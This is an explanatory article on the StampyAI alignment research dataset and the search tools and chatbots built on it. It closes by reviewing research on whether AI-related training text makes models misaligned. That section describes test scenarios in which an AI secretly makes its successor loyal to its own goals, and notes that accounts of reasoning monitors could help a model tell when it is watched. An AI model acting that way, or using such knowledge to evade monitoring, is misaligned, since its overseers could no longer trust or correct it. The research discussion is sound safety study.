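Kirchner and colleagues built three prototypes on version 1.0. One was an interactive map of the field that showed an article's title when the user selected its point. Another was a search tool. The user pasted in the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the tool embedded the post with SPECTER and used Pinecone to find the articles with the closest embeddings. An "Explain" button sent the post's abstract and a search result to an OpenAI model, which described their similarities and differences.

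For the last prototype, the team fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters, on the dataset and designed a prompt that made it summarize an alignment article. The paper includes a picture of each tool but no measurements of how accurate the summaries were or how relevant the search results were.

The search tool probably suited researchers better than newcomers, because a user had to already know of one relevant post. *AI Alignment Literature*, a volunteer's blog post from September 2022, describes the next attempt. Several software engineers who had worked together on Stampy's website formed Alignment Ecosystem Development, and the volunteer joined them to make the dataset searchable for alignment researchers. A few demonstrations went online.

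### AlignmentSearch

In early 2023, a LessWrong user offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could answer common misconceptions about AI risk. Many people were hearing about the subject for the first time, and the sponsor doubted that they would read long introductions. Three students at McGill University responded by building AlignmentSearch, which combined version 1.0 of the dataset with ChatGPT.

AlignmentSearch used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and has a language model answer from them:

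1. In advance, the students cut the dataset into passages of about 220 tokens and attached the author and title to each. An OpenAI model then made an embedding of every passage.
2. When a user asked a question, the program made an embedding of the question and found the passages closest to it.
3. The program put these passages into a prompt, together with the question and instructions on how to cite.
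4. ChatGPT wrote an answer with links to the sources.

The author and title help a search find relevant paragraphs. For example, Paul Christiano rarely mentions his own name in his paragraphs, so a search for his view of interpretability might miss them without this information.

Embedding the whole dataset, 1.2 GB at the time, cost about $50. The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat foolish claims, but kept posts on subjects other than AI. Those posts sometimes helped, for example when someone described a cognitive bias and wanted to know its name. For follow-up questions, the program also gave ChatGPT the user's last four queries and the previous answer.

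The bounty's sponsor had recommended retrieval over fine-tuning. The sponsor argued that a chatbot summarising passages may give an irrelevant answer but is less likely to contradict what people in the field usually think. This is a sensible argument for an introductory tool, though such a chatbot will also tend to repeat the field's mistakes.

### How good were the answers?

The students reported "a massive boost" in quality over plain ChatGPT and said the answers were at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot. They based this on their own reading of the answers and gave no scores. The bounty result doesn't establish the quality of the answers either, because the sponsor awarded the money to a different entry and called it the only submission, although AlignmentSearch and at least two other chatbots appeared in the same discussion.

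One reader asked the chatbot AlignmentSearch why people think AI is an existential risk. The answer mentioned a self-improving superintelligence that might turn people into paper clips, added that some people find the problem vague or unlikely, and then discussed the need for technical research. It had citations throughout, but it never explained why a superintelligence would do this, which is what a newcomer would want to know. The reader concluded that the chatbot had trouble with basic questions.

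The students agreed that this was sometimes true. They saw fewer such errors with the full dataset, but they had not yet put it online, so readers had been testing a version with only part of the data. They also planned to make the search favour Stampy's human-written answers.

More text might not have fixed the problem. At version 1.0's average of 1.7 tokens per word, a 220-token passage has about 130 words, which is too short for most arguments. Researchers also write mainly for people who already know the basics, so the passages closest to a basic question may mention the answer without explaining it.

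The other obvious weakness was that version 1.0 stopped in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. The students said they were working on daily or weekly updates. AlignmentSearch later stopped working when its access to OpenAI's models was cancelled, and its makers directed users to the Stampy chatbot.

### What the Stampy chatbot added

AISafety.info built the Stampy chatbot on the students' work and launched it as an early prototype. The chatbot used AISafety.info's own version of the dataset, which avoided the cutoff as long as someone kept running the scraper.

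Three other additions were meant to help newcomers. A glossary shows a one-sentence, human-written definition when the reader hovers over a technical term such as "Goodhart's law" (the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it). Readers can choose among three levels of difficulty. After each answer, the chatbot suggests follow-up questions that already have human-written answers, which appear on a darker background.

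The difficulty levels change only the instructions to the language model. A beginner and an expert who ask the same question get answers from the same passages, so poorly chosen sources can still make a simple answer worse. The follow-up questions are probably the more useful addition, because they lead readers to text that somebody has checked.

At launch, the language model always wrote the first answer. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes a better arrangement, in which the chatbot gives a human-written answer if one exists and otherwise generates one. The page also warns that Stampy will sometimes make things up, and advises readers to check the sources. Citations make checking easier, but a model can still misreport a passage it cites correctly.

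### How visitors used it

A volunteer watched all the available screen recordings of the chatbot from early June to early August 2024 and described them in *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*. Most of the early recordings showed developers testing the site. Many visitors scrolled around briefly and left. Some picked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another question. The volunteer thought this suggested "a very casual level of interest".

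A few people asked serious questions. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't change its objective to something easier. A game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice on moving into AI safety. A visitor in Iowa asked about an alignment principle based on cooperation that benefits everyone, and had to rephrase the question a few times before the answers were on topic. The volunteer found the replies to all of them satisfactory. People also used the chatbot in Spanish and Chinese, apparently without trouble.

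The recordings showed several failures:

- A question about whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message.
- Another question got no response within a few minutes.
- Some answers began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. The volunteer traced this to a bug in how the program summarised the conversation, and worked out a fix.
- The chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, sometimes introduced itself as Claude.
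- A visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated answer, although the site had a human-written one.

The last failure suggests that giving human-written answers first either began later or worked only when a visitor picked a question from the list.

Screen recordings can show where a site breaks and when people leave, but not whether a visitor understood the answer or changed their mind. The review also doesn't include a count of visits. "Satisfactory" was one volunteer's opinion, and the answers weren't systematically checked against their sources.

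It is even harder to tell how much the dataset contributed. Claude could probably have answered most of these questions without it. When the bounty was announced, one commenter predicted that GPT-4 with a large enough context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would beat any custom chatbot. Another would have preferred a carefully edited list of questions and answers. Both objections are stronger now, since current models know far more about alignment and many can search the web. A fair test would ask one model the same questions with and without the retrieved passages, and have graders score the answers without knowing which are which.

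### Use by researchers and companies

Jacques Thibodeau, one of the dataset's makers, wrote in 2024 that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used it and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had used it for evaluations (tests of how a model behaves or what it can do). He mentioned this in passing while looking for people to help with a new research assistant, and gave no details of either use. His account is plausible because the dataset is free and easy to download, but the claim about OpenAI would be true even if one person there had only tried it out.

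Work on the assistant continued the plan from 2022. In a funding proposal, Thibodeau set the goal of making alignment researchers 10 to 100 times more productive in the year before AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten human survival.

A more recent case involves the scraper's code. The 2026 database of AI safety papers read by Claude now holds nearly 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags. A researcher can use it to find everything on one technique, or to look for datasets that earlier papers have released. Its maker had collected papers through their citations, which works badly for forum posts because a post can discuss ten of the papers in the database without having a formal list of references. The search also missed two papers from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, and everything from the journal Distill. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*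 lists both the Thread and Distill as sources.

The database's maker had not found a systematic way to choose posts. One of the scraper's developers suggested reusing StampyAI's code, and the maker is now building on that code to add posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs.

(A personalised feed of AI safety research also carries several of the dataset's sources, including Import AI and Stampy's answers. The overlap isn't enough to show that the feed uses the dataset.)

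### Should anyone train a model on it?

The dataset's description on Hugging Face warns users who train language models that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". The concern is that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people may learn that AI systems behave this way. Retrieval carries less of this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights, although the same bias can affect which passages the chatbot finds.

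The dataset may also be of little use for training a model to help with alignment research. An engineer at Google argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that finished papers and posts show little of how people do research, since a ten-page paper can take years of thought. The engineer proposed collecting document edit histories, meeting recordings, and videos of researchers explaining their work as they go instead. A model could then learn to predict a researcher's next edit. The engineer acknowledged that constant recording would make some people uncomfortable and could leak sensitive work.

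This objection was a good one in the early days of ChatGPT. It is probably weaker now, because developers train models by trial and reward on tasks with checkable results, and models can learn working methods that way without a record of anyone using them. But that doesn't make the dataset more valuable for training, since most of it has been on the public web for years and large models have probably been trained on much of it already.

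The best evidence on the doom problem comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before any of the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

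| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI-written documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI-written documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the article scenarios. None matched the textbook scenarios, so those test whether a model had learned something general. In these tests, the documents about aligned AI had a large effect and those about misaligned AI had none.

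Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter flagged more than 9% of the training data, including science fiction and ordinary machine learning articles. So the improvement can't be credited to removing alignment research in particular.

Tice and colleagues used the StampyAI version of the Alignment Research Dataset as one of several sources for 529 documents that they labelled by hand to test their filter. Of these, 230 showed AI systems or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people, and the filter had to catch every one. The dataset isn't in the training mix they list, so their experiment did not test the effect of training on it.

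Version 1.0 of the dataset has 89 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the 550 billion that each model in the study was trained on, so adding it to a full training run would probably change little. Fine-tuning a model on the dataset is riskier, because the text is added late, with much less other text to dilute it. When the researchers added their documents near the end of training, the effect on the models before assistant training was larger, and some of the harm from the documents about misaligned AI remained after it.

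The dataset probably can't supply the helpful kind of text either. The effective documents often described an AI that considers a harmful action, rejects it, and explains why. Alignment researchers mostly write about what could go wrong, and the researchers who ran the test found only "rare instances" of positive examples when collecting documents for it. They also suggest that detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when it is being watched. This concern applies to the dataset's many discussions of oversight, including the optimistic ones.

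These were small models answering simple questions, and choosing the right option is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The added documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, considers the effect of AI-related text real but is unsure whether it is among the most important risks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites later work on the subject by OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, so O'Brien does not make filtering a central recommendation. He also rejects the idea that people should censor what they write about AI.
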